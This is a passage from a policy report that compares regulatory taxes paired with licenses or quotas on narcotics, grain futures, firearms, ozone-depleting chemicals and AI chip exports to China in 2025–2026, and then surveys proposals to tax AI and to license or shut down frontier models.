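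Hammitt gives most of the credit to the tradable allowances. EPA expected to need four officials to run them, compared with 32 for separate controls on each use. The government could also lower the number of allowances quickly whenever the treaty changed. He describes the tax mainly as a way to capture some of the profit that the free allowances gave producers. That description fits 1994 and 1995 well but leaves out the years when companies did not use all their allowances.

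Rooper's *What Fixing the Ozone Layer Can Teach Us About Carbon Import Fees* (2024) draws lessons from the American taxes for charging imports according to the pollution from making them. It was published by the Climate Leadership Council, which campaigns for a carbon fee. The IRS did something close to that with its table of standard weights for imported products, and the tax on those products raised $70 million in 1995.

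The tax on imported products also needed many corrections. While preparing the 1993 statistics, the IRS had to correct it on 391 returns, for a total of only $1.9 million. In 1994 importers claimed credits and refunds worth $7.9 million out of $56.9 million, or 14 percent, while sellers of the chemicals claimed back about 0.2 percent. A carbon import fee would cover many more goods, and the emissions from making steel or cement vary more between factories than a standard table can easily capture.

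Congress has not combined an excise with allowances for the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* notes that HCFCs fall under EPA allowances without an excise, with a complete phase-out due in 2030. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 requires EPA to cut production and consumption of HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, by 85 percent by 2036, also through allowances without an excise. EPA gives away most of the HFC allowances based on companies' past production and imports, so the companies that receive them keep any extra profit the limit creates.

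## Paying for permission to export AI chips, 2025 and 2026

Unlike with HFCs, the Trump administration has tried to secure for the government a share of sellers' profit on AI chips sold to China, without a new act of Congress. Sellers already needed an export license, and the administration added a price, first as a negotiated share of revenue and later as a tariff.

### From a 15 percent deal to a 25 percent tariff

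The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Nvidia responded with weaker AI chips that stayed within the limits, including the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped H20 exports too, and about three months later it told Nvidia that they could resume, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, President Trump announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China.

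Accounts differ on whether the decision to allow the sales came before the payment, and the order matters. Becher dates the change of policy to July. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, writes that the change followed the companies' agreement to pay.

The 15 percent share never became a regulation. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told House investigators under oath on December 2, 2026, that the administration had expressed an "intent or expectation" of payment, and that he had turned it down because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing." News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026) notes that his testimony does not settle whether any money changed hands.

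On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the two companies could sell China stronger chips, the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X, in return for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told lawmakers that Trump had opened at 50 percent, that he had suggested 15, and that he had accepted when Trump settled on 25.

| Date | Chips | Payment | Legal form |
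|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Nvidia H20, AMD MI308 | 15% of revenue from China | Announced agreement with no published rule |
| December 2025 | Nvidia H200, AMD MI325X | 25% of sales | Presidential announcement |
| January 2026 | H200, MI325X and any chip with the same specifications | 25% of import value | Tariff under a 1962 trade law |

### Two rules that meet at the border

The permission and the charge took effect on the same day, January 15, 2026, in separate documents from separate parts of the government.

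The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export licensing, issued the permission in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then BIS had presumed that it would deny any application to send such chips to China. It now judges each application on its merits if the chip is below limits on total processing performance, a measure of computing speed adjusted for the precision of the arithmetic, and on how fast the chip can exchange data with its memory. The H200 and the MI325X are both below these limits.

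Applicants must also certify several things:

- Exports will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- Exports of the model to China and Macau will total no more than half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The chips are not for military users, and the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely.
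- An independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China, under conditions that do not include payment.

The supply conditions resemble the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American buyers before selling to China. The Senate included the act in its version of the defense bill for fiscal year 2026, but negotiators left it out of the final law in December 2025. BIS then adopted a similar idea by rule. The agency can amend the rule without asking Congress and, under the export control law, without first inviting public comment.

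A presidential proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), imposes the charge as a 25 percent duty on imported chips within two narrow technical bands. The White House named the H200 and the MI325X as chips the duty would cover, according to GHY's *U.S. Imposes 25% Tariff on Semiconductors Under Section 232*. The proclamation does not mention China or export licenses.

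Two features nonetheless make the duty fall mainly on chips bound for China. It exempts chips for large American data centers, research, startups, repairs, consumer products, civil industry and government, which leaves few domestic uses subject to the duty. It also denies drawback, the refund that importers can usually claim when they re-export goods.

The BIS rule closes off direct shipment of chips from Taiwan to Shanghai without entry into the United States. It keeps the presumption of denial for chips shipped from a third country and requires testing within American customs territory. The testing requirement also seems to rule out foreign trade zones, which are secure sites that the law treats as outside customs territory, where importers can hold goods without paying duty.

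### One shipment, step by step

Suppose Nvidia sells 1,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company for $30,000 each, a round figure chosen for illustration.

1. Nvidia applies to BIS with its certifications, a description of the buyer's security, and a list of foreign companies that will use the chips remotely.
2. BIS consults other agencies, usually the Defense, State and Energy departments, and approves or refuses the license.
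3. The chips arrive from Taiwan. Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, charges 25 percent of their $30 million value, or $7.5 million, which goes to the Treasury.
4. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale tests a sample. Nvidia pays its fee and sends the certificate to BIS.
5. Nvidia declares the export, and the chips leave under the license.
6. Chinese officials decide whether to let them in. By August 2026 they were granting import licenses case by case, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

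BIS never handles the money, and customs officers collect the same $7.5 million whoever the buyer is. Formally, the tariff would remain in force if BIS withdrew the rule, and the rule would remain in force if the President ended the tariff. In practice, few covered chips would owe the duty without the rule, and the license would be free without the duty.

### How much money came in

BIS licensed far more chips than companies sold. Companies applied to export 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, in licenses issued between December 2025 and May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) made the records public in November. Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s, which leaves about 300,000 for AMD.

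The tables, dated May 11, were labeled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August, Nvidia reported its first sales, less than 1 percent of that quarter's data center revenue, and wrote off $400 million of excess H200 stock (BigGo Finance, *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%*, 2026).

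Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's product family then rose sharply, to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. But on November 17 Colette Kress, who was standing in as chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

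The government does not seem to have published what it collected. If importers had paid the duty on the full price of every licensed chip sold that quarter, the Treasury would have received $600 million. The true figure is probably lower, because importers pay on the declared import value, which may be less than the final price. Some of the chips could also have been H20s, which the tariff does not cover. The August 2025 arrangement probably brought in nothing from Nvidia, if Teter's refusal held, and it is unclear what AMD paid.

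### Three legal objections

The export control law of 2018 forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. A share of revenue that a company must pay to get a license looks like such a fee. The government could reply that the ban covers only filing charges, not a percentage of later sales. Under that reading, BIS could not charge $100 to process an application yet could charge $100 million to grant it, which Congress is unlikely to have meant. Huang also did not help the government's case when, according to BigGo Finance, he described the 25 percent as a licensing fee for inspecting the technology.

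The Constitution also says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this clause strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge of 0.125 percent of cargo value as applied to exports. The government had called the charge a fee for using ports, but the Court answered that a real fee must roughly match the service the exporter receives, and that cargo value is a poor measure of how much dredging a ship needs. A 25 percent charge on chips does much worse on that test, because the most obvious service is the laboratory check, and exporters pay for that separately.

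The companies could lawfully sell the chips to China only with a license that the administration controlled. This weakens the argument that the 15 percent deal was voluntary because no law made them sell there. If consent under those terms were enough, the government could avoid the ban on export taxes by requiring a license for any product and charging for the license.

The tariff is less open to the constitutional objection because it is legally a tax on imports, and the Export Clause bars only taxes on goods leaving a state. There is also some evidence that the duty isn't only about exports. The exemption for American data centers covers only those that add more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, so a smaller commercial operator that qualified for no other exemption would owe 25 percent on an H200 it kept in the United States.

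Opponents can reply by citing the Court's 1886 statement that the clause also covers charges imposed because of a product's intended export. An importer of H200s who plans to install them in a large Ohio data center pays nothing, while one who plans to ship them to Shenzhen pays a quarter of their value and cannot get it back. The ozone tax was easier to defend on this point because it applied to a manufacturer's first sale wherever the chemical went. A court that looked at the chip duty's practical effect would probably find it hard to distinguish from an export tax, though a court that looked at its form could uphold it.

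The last objection is that the President may have no power to impose a charge at all. On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down tariffs that Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency law. That law lets the President "regulate" imports, which the government argued includes imposing tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts answered that taxes can serve regulatory ends, but a power to regulate does not include a power to tax unless Congress grants one. He also pointed out that the same phrase in the law covers exports, which Congress itself may not tax. The dissenters regarded tariffs as a traditional way of regulating imports.

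Under this reasoning, the 15 percent share is unlawful if it rests on the export control law, which authorizes the regulation of exports but does not mention charging for them. The law's catch-all provision allows other necessary actions only if they are "not otherwise prohibited by law," and the fee ban is one such prohibition.

The tariff has firmer support. It rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President adjust imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court accepted license fees on imported oil under that law in 1976, and *Learning Resources* did not disturb that authority. The tariff's weak point is its connection to the security threat. The proclamation describes a country that depends too heavily on foreign chips, but taxing H200s on their way to China does nothing to reduce that dependence. The chips also pass through the United States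 largely because BIS requires it. A challenger's closest precedent is probably the 1980 ruling that Section 232 did not let a President use an import charge to reach domestic fuel.

A court may not decide any of this for a long time. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest right to sue, but both need licenses from the administration they would be suing. Huang told the House committees that Nvidia would have preferred a lower rate but valued the chance to sell in China.

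### Who gets the chips and who gets the profit

The payment has so far had little visible effect on who receives the chips. As with the ozone-depleting chemicals, when the government limits the quantity of a product, a tax on it first reduces the extra profit created by scarcity. Huang's readiness to accept 25 percent suggests that the rate was well within Nvidia's margin. According to BigGo Finance, he told lawmakers that 50 percent would have made it very hard to turn a profit, though he had an incentive to say so.

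Chinese import restrictions constrained sales more than the BIS limits, which sales did not come close to reaching. At the illustrative price of $30,000, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips, about a seventh of the H200s that BIS had approved. Chinese officials at first blocked the H200, then let in small numbers while sending larger volumes through Hong Kong. Nvidia may have lost a few sales to Chinese chipmakers because their products do not bear the duty, but buyers without an import permit could not get the chip at all.

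The duty also leaves the screening of buyers entirely to the license, because a bank and a company with military ties would pay the same rate. Seven of the nine approvals that EconoTimes lists by name are for exactly 75,000 chips, which looks more like a standard ceiling than a judgment about each buyer. Some buyers had a second allotment. For example, BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for Tencent and another 75,000 AMD chips for a Tencent subsidiary.

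### Whether the money weakens the controls

Critics worry more about how the payment affects officials than how it affects price, because an official who refuses a license also gives up revenue. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, said in August 2025, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either." After Huang's testimony, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the administration had "put U.S. national security up for sale."

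Huang's account of the bargaining supports part of this criticism. A tax that Congress sets applies whether or not an official likes the applicant, but here the President negotiated the price with the company that wanted permission. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Revenue may not have been the reason for the hurry, since Nvidia was lobbying hard and the President had already announced the policy.

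The approved buyers are also awkward for the administration because the House committee found that four of them, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, were on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that some approved buyers appeared on the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. The Defense Department's list is separate from the BIS test of whether a buyer is a military user under the export rules.

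Defenders also respond to the security objections. Kessler argued that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem," meaning that Chinese developers would keep building on American chips instead of switching to domestic ones. Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred. BIS approved only about a quarter of the requested chips, although companies may have asked for more than they expected to get.

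A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 tightened the controls. It requires licenses for chips in foreign data centers that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires them for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The rule suggests that the administration cared about more than revenue, but the route it closed earned the government nothing, because the American duty does not apply to chips that go from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia. Refusing a large paying customer would be better evidence that the money does not influence decisions.

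The government's share could become more tempting. A quarter of $2.4 billion is trivial in the federal budget, but Huang estimates that the Chinese market Nvidia has left is worth about $100 billion a year, and a quarter of that would be $25 billion. Trump also said in early December that he had thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia, which would give it an interest in the company's sales everywhere. When lawmakers asked Huang about selling Blackwell chips to China, he said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same 25 percent.

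## What the cases share and where they differ

Congress set the tax rates in four of the five schemes. For AI chips, the President set the charge under a trade law, and the license came from a separate agency rule.

| Scheme | Taxed | Who paid | Control beside the tax | Who kept the records | Legal basis | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcotics and marijuana, 1914–1970 | Being in the trade; later, packages and marijuana transfers | Makers, druggists, doctors; marijuana buyers | Order forms, which for narcotics only registrants could buy | Buyers and sellers, with tax collectors listing registrants | Taxing power | Replaced in 1970 by registration and quotas under the commerce power |
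| Grain futures, 1921–1922 | Sales outside approved exchanges | Sellers, in principle | Agriculture Secretary's approval of exchanges | Exchange members | Taxing power | Struck down in 1922; re-enacted that year under the commerce power |
| Firearms, from 1934 | Making and transferring listed weapons; dealing in them | Makers, sellers and dealers | Approval of each buyer; no new civilian machine guns since 1986 | A central federal registry | Taxing power; commerce power for the 1986 ban | In force for machine guns and destructive devices; mostly unenforced for the rest |
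| Ozone-depleting chemicals, from 1990 | Each pound, weighted by damage; imported products; stocks | Producers, importers, holders of stock | Shrinking EPA allowances | EPA for allowances, IRS for tax | Taxing power; Clean Air Act for the quota | In force, with little left to tax since 1996 |
| AI chip exports, from 2025 | Certain chips entering the US, at 25% of value | Importers | Export license and a cap tied to US sales | BIS for licenses, customs for duty | 1962 trade law; 2018 export control law | In force, but Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026 |

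### Which part did the restricting

Over the long run, the power to refuse a buyer or cap a quantity was usually a tighter restriction than the tax rate. The narcotics tax was too small to deter anyone, so access depended on the order form. The firearms tax was prohibitive at first, but as inflation eroded it, the approval process became the main barrier for most weapons. For machine guns, the main barrier became the 1986 limit. Nobody was meant to pay the grain tax, which served as a threat that pushed exchanges to seek approval.

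The ozone tax fits this pattern least well. Until 1994 the quota was too loose to limit companies, and the tax probably caused part of the early drop in use of the chemicals.

Silencers come closest to an experiment, because the tax and the approval requirement fell seven months apart. The $200 tax dropped to zero in January 2026, and in August a judge removed the approval requirement for many buyers. Krebs (2026) reports in *‘Confusing for Everyone.’ Suppressor Sales Boom Even as Many Gun Shops Wait* that sales then boomed while many gun shops were still waiting for federal guidance. If the tax had been the only obstacle, the ruling should have changed little. Gun-rights activists had long complained about the form, the fingerprints and the wait, ABC News reported. But some buyers may have hurried in case a higher court restored the rules, and a few weeks of strong sales are poor evidence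 of lasting demand.

Record-keeping did not itself stop anyone from buying, but it deterred people who expected the records to reach the police, such as marijuana buyers and owners of illegal guns. This lasted until the Supreme Court's Fifth Amendment rulings largely protected them from punishment for staying off the lists.

In the chip case, the strongest limits came from outside the American scheme. China required most of each buyer's American-licensed allowance, which James put at up to 100,000 chips, to stay outside the mainland. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia then stopped shipping and left Chinese data center sales out of its forecast.

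### When one part fell away

Controls that depended on a tax for their legal authority were at risk once the tax was gone. The grain rules fell with the grain tax in 1922, and the silencer registry fell after Congress set its tax to zero. Congress could have repealed the ozone tax in 1995 without affecting the EPA's allowances, which had separate legal authority. When it repealed the narcotics tax in 1970, it kept registration and order forms by giving them a new legal basis in the same act.

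In September 2026 the California Attorney General (2026) and other states called registration the "load-bearing wall" of the 1934 firearms law. That fairly describes how the law worked for buyers, but the registry's legal basis was the tax.

Machine guns are the exception. ATF stopped collecting the tax on new civilian machine guns after 1986, and courts disagreed about whether the registration rules remained valid. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas describes two appeals courts, in 1992 and 1994, that kept enforcing the rules because the power to tax still existed. Unlike with silencers, Congress had left the $200 rate in the statute. That difference matters little if the test is how much money the tax raises, and it shows that the outcome depends on the court as well as on the design of the tax.

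A registry that depends on a tax is also vulnerable to any narrow majority that can pass a budget bill. The Senate's budget rules let a simple majority cut the firearms tax in 2025 but not repeal the registry. Members of Congress later urged the Justice Department not to appeal the Texas ruling, arguing that the judge had adopted the position Congress took when it passed the tax cut (Office of Senator Daines, 2026). They wrote after the ruling, so their letter is better evidence of what they wanted than of what the whole majority had intended.

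In none of the five cases did the permission disappear while the tax remained. The closest example is the 1912 tax on white phosphorus matches, which relied mainly on price. It succeeded when safe matches cost almost the same as white phosphorus ones, which are about the easiest conditions for a tax to work.

### How often Congress moved to the commerce power

Narcotics, grain futures and firearms all relied on the taxing power for their main domestic controls. Congress moved two of the three to the commerce power, grain futures in four months and narcotics in 56 years. The ozone quota and the chip license did not need to be moved because neither depended on a tax.

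Congress never moved the firearms registry from the taxing power to the commerce power, though it had many chances. In 1994 Judge Wiener pointed out that Congress had not re-enacted the law under the commerce power "in all the decades that have ensued." Two years later, another appeals court observed that every federal gun law after the 1934 Act had used the commerce power.

The government's success in court probably explains this. The Supreme Court rejected the grain tax, so Congress had to find another basis at once. The Court upheld the firearms dealer tax in 1937, and lower courts accepted the registry on the same reasoning for decades. The government lost a firearms case in 1968 over self-incrimination, but Congress could fix that problem without changing the power it relied on. Because the tax had held up in court for so long, the government had no pressing reason to prepare for its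 disappearance.

The commerce power also has limits. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not use it to regulate gun possession near a school, because possession was not economic activity, although ten years later the Court let Congress ban home-grown marijuana. A registry re-enacted under the commerce power would be secure for a silencer that a factory ships to another state, but more open to challenge for one that a hobbyist makes and keeps at home.

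### Fixed rates and rising rates

Inflation has removed nearly all of the real value of the fixed $200 firearms tax, while yearly increases have raised the ozone tax faster than prices.

But a fixed yearly increase also weakens with time. The ozone tax's extra 45 cents was an 8.4 percent rise in 1996. In 2027 it will be 2.3 percent, and in any year when inflation is higher than that, the tax will lose real value. If Congress had raised the firearms tax each year by the same share of its starting rate, about $17, the tax would have reached about $1,730 by 2025, roughly a third of the $5,000 needed to match the 1934 burden. A fixed increase works well over a decade or two, but a tax meant to last a century needs to follow a price index or the price of the product.

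The tax rate mattered only when the tax restricted a product by raising its price. Inflation did not weaken the Harrison Act's controls, because they required only that a tax exist, and the one-dollar rate was already trivial. It also made little difference to machine guns after 1986, when scarcity pushed their price far above the tax. Raising the ozone tax after 1996 had little effect on production, which had already ended. Inflation does not erode the chip duty, because the duty is a percentage of declared value.

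A tax meant only to raise money does not need to keep pace in the same way. In the 1990s Congress charged five cents on each barrel of oil to pay for cleaning up spills. Boroshok explains that collection stopped in July 1993 for a year because the fund held more than its $1 billion limit. That made sense for a tax with a target sum, but a tax meant to discourage a purchase has to continue for as long as the government wants the purchase discouraged.

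### Differences that limit the comparison

The number of people officials had to watch varied enormously. EPA believed that seven firms made CFCs in the United States, while nearly 400,000 dealers were registered under the narcotics laws in 1967 and Americans transferred about 2.2 million taxed or formerly taxed weapons in 2025. When there are only a handful of producers, the government can collect a tax at the factory and check each company's reports. But it can do this only for companies it knows about, as the CFC smugglers showed.

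The availability of substitutes also varied, often among users of the same product. Electronics factories gave up CFCs much sooner than car owners did. Grain traders had the easiest alternative, since they could trade the same contract untaxed on an approved exchange, while addicts had no real substitute for morphine.

Firearms are a stranger case because Congress left a substitute untaxed. The 1934 Act excluded handguns, so anyone who wanted a concealable gun could buy a pistol without paying the $200 tax. Low sales of the taxed weapons therefore can't show that fewer people carried concealed guns.

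The last difference is how long the product stays in use. A limit on new supplies affects a drug quickly, because buyers use it up. Machine guns made before May 1986 are still changing hands forty years later. With durable goods, lawmakers also have to deal with existing owners, and the original firearms registry's treatment of them conflicted with the Fifth Amendment. Refrigerant falls in between, since it can stay sealed in a cooling system for years and mechanics can recover it for reuse. AI chips have very few sellers, as CFCs did, and stay in use for years, as guns do.

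### Why these five are the ones people remember

People mostly remember the regulatory taxes that somebody challenged in court or admired, so these five are a poor sample for judging how such taxes usually fare.

The regulatory taxes that reach the Supreme Court tend to be extreme ones, with ruinous rates or prison sentences, while a tax that a trade pays without dispute leaves few records. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Taxing Power* (2024) describes the decisions against regulatory taxes as a few exceptions from the 1920s and 1930s to a generally broad reading of the power. The grain tax is one of those exceptions, so this report's set, in which the Court rejected one scheme in five, probably overstates the risk that the Court will strike down a regulatory tax. Less extreme cases include packaging rules for tobacco and margarine, which Justia's *Purposes of Taxation*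 lists among the regulations the Court sustained. The Court also upheld the heavy tax on colored margarine in *McCray v. United States* (1904), holding, in Justia's summary, that judges may not take over the legislature's choice of what to tax.

In 1934, the year of the National Firearms Act, Congress also used taxes to limit cotton and tobacco production. The Bankhead Act taxed cotton above a grower's allotment, and the Kerr Act taxed tobacco sales while giving relief to growers who agreed to cut back. *Congressional Power to Control Production*, a law review article, called the two farm acts "sustainable, if at all," only under the taxing or commerce power. Congress repealed both in 1936, soon after the Supreme Court struck down a related farm tax, and in 1938 it imposed marketing quotas under the commerce power instead. In 1950 it also replaced the margarine taxes with labeling rules based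 on interstate commerce. Including these cases makes a move to the commerce power look common and the firearms registry look more unusual.

Admiration distorts the sample differently, because a tax like the one on ozone-depleting chemicals would probably have attracted little study if its treaty had failed. The Climate Leadership Council presents the ozone tax alongside a treaty that all 197 countries joined and a projected recovery of the ozone layer to its 1980 level by 2040. Hoerner called the tax the most significant American example of a classic environmental tax and a useful model. The treaty deserves its praise, but that praise makes the tax look more effective than the comparison with Canada and Europe suggests.

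The list also leaves out taxes that Congress considered but did not enact, such as the 1892 grain tax and the handgun clause of the 1934 firearms bill. The taxes that became law had survived opposition from the people they would affect, and that opposition shaped what they covered.

Finally, every scheme in the table combined a charge with some form of permission or limit, so the five cannot show whether the combination works better than either part alone. Testing that would require comparing them with schemes that had only one part, such as Britain's 1920 gun licensing or the current American allowances for HFCs. Nobody has made either comparison in a way that separates the effect of the tax from the effects of other differences between the schemes.

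## Combining a chip levy with licensing of frontier AI

By late 2026 members of Congress had proposed several taxes on AI and several ways for the government to license or stop the largest models, mostly in separate bills. None of the bills described below would both charge a levy on each chip and require a license to train.

### What lawmakers want to tax

A tax on AI can fall on the chips, the computing they do, the electricity they use, or tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models read and write. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, compare these options and conclude that a tax should complement other AI rules, not replace them. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists two hardware taxes, one on computer equipment and the other a tariff or export fee on AI chips. Data center operators, importers or exporters would pay them.

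The main bills leave the chips alone.

| Bill | What it would tax | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) | The value of tokens or revenue from AI services, whichever yields more | 2% on tokens or 3% on revenue, rising with unemployment |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825) | AI companies with yearly gross receipts of at least $200 million | 50%, once, paid in company stock |
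| Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (H.R. 10102) | Electricity used by data centers above 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |

In August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two colleagues introduced the first of three bills, which would tax AI tokens to pay for jobs in housing, child care and other fields (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wrote the second. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon estimates that the third, her own, would raise about $1.76 billion a year (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). Senator Ron Wyden has also outlined a tax on the gross receipts of data center operators.

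Republicans are more doubtful. Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it down or send it elsewhere (*Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026), though Senator Josh Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad."

### Permits and shutdown orders

The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Sanders, Casar and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are promoting, comes closest to a frontier license. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes their plan for a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department would in effect issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, according to Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026). Its secretary would define "advanced," could change the threshold as the technology improved, and would have full access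 to the labs' data centers and computer systems. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

Other proposals would let companies train without permission but give officials a way to intervene:

- Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).
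- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill applies to models that cost at least $100 million to train (James (2026), *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*).
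- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require federal testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).
- A draft that lawmakers released in June would license the auditors who check developers, instead of the developers themselves (Nextgov, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026)).

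The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the Trump administration already runs a "de facto AI model licensing system." It wants Congress to replace that system with a power to temporarily restrict a model, subject to court review.

### Proposals that join hardware and permission

The closest match is *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes making access to the newest AI chips conditional on taking part in frontier regulation. Only developers under oversight could train potentially risky models, and others would struggle to gather enough computing power to do so secretly. Because developers get chips in return for accepting oversight, the proposal works more like the ozone allowances than the ozone tax.

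Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), a hostile account, says the bill containing Sanders's stock tax would also create an entirely new regulatory regime for the industry. But the tax falls on companies, so it would give officials no record of where chips are.

An early proposal by Sammet and Wale, written for an AI governance hackathon, would tax each training run according to the model's size and the amount of training data. Developers would also have to write a risk analysis and keep logs from their chips for at least a year. In their example, a model the size of GPT-3, released in 2020, would owe $1 billion, about 200 times what the training run cost. A tax that high would work as a ban, as the match tax did, and the logs would help officials find anyone who ignored it.

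Faivre and Cen suggest two looser connections. Developers whose systems score well on safety tests could pay less, and the revenue could fund oversight. They note that Congress provided at most $10 million in fiscal year 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models.

### Objections to taxing compute

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes such taxes, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that higher costs would slow the spread of a technology that raises productivity, especially among small firms. It also doubts that the government needs the money. ITIF calculates that labor's share of national income, about 57 percent, would have to fall five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell. But a slower decline could still leave revenue growing more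 slowly than the programs it pays for. ITIF also considers mass unemployment from AI extremely unlikely.

Those last two points matter for Casar's bill but much less for a levy meant to support a license. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the debate moved to choosing a tax before lawmakers had decided what it should do. A levy meant to show officials where the chips are could succeed even if it raised little money.

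The economic objection is harder to answer. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, cites the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax the goods businesses use to make other goods, because the economy then produces less and there is less to share out. He also quotes the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who likened a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution." The Reason Foundation, in *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, draws on Korinek and Lockwood to distinguish taxes on the final users of AI from taxes on computing equipment.

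Economists could defend taxing CFCs, a widely used industrial input, because the theoretical case against taxing inputs does not apply to those that harm third parties. This reasoning fits chips less well, because the harm a chip does depends on how its owner uses it, while a pound of CFC-12 does the same damage whoever releases it.

A tax on final users would avoid Albrecht's objection, and *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of token taxes, adds another reason to prefer tokens. If a company halves the arithmetic needed to produce a thousand tokens, a tax on computing falls by half even though the tokens replace just as much human work. Tokens are a worse base for a frontier license, though, because the license would control the training of new models, which a token tax mostly misses, as Faivre and Cen observe. Tokens are also hard to define, as a critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's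 *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* points out. Chips are physical objects, so officials can see and count them much more easily than they can track software that anyone can copy, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes.

Critics worry most about companies relocating. ITIF lists Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as alternatives to the United States, and the Tax Foundation makes a similar argument against ending immediate tax write-offs for data centers. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute expects companies to keep building American data centers even without subsidies, which suggests that a small extra cost would not drive them away. But a 25 percent levy would cost a profitable company roughly ten times as much as losing immediate write-offs, which would cost about 2 percent of the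 hardware's price, assuming a five-year write-off schedule, the 21 percent corporate tax and a 7 percent cost of money.

### Where to collect

The simplest way to collect a chip levy is at the chipmaker's first American sale and at the port, which is how the IRS collected most of the ozone tax.

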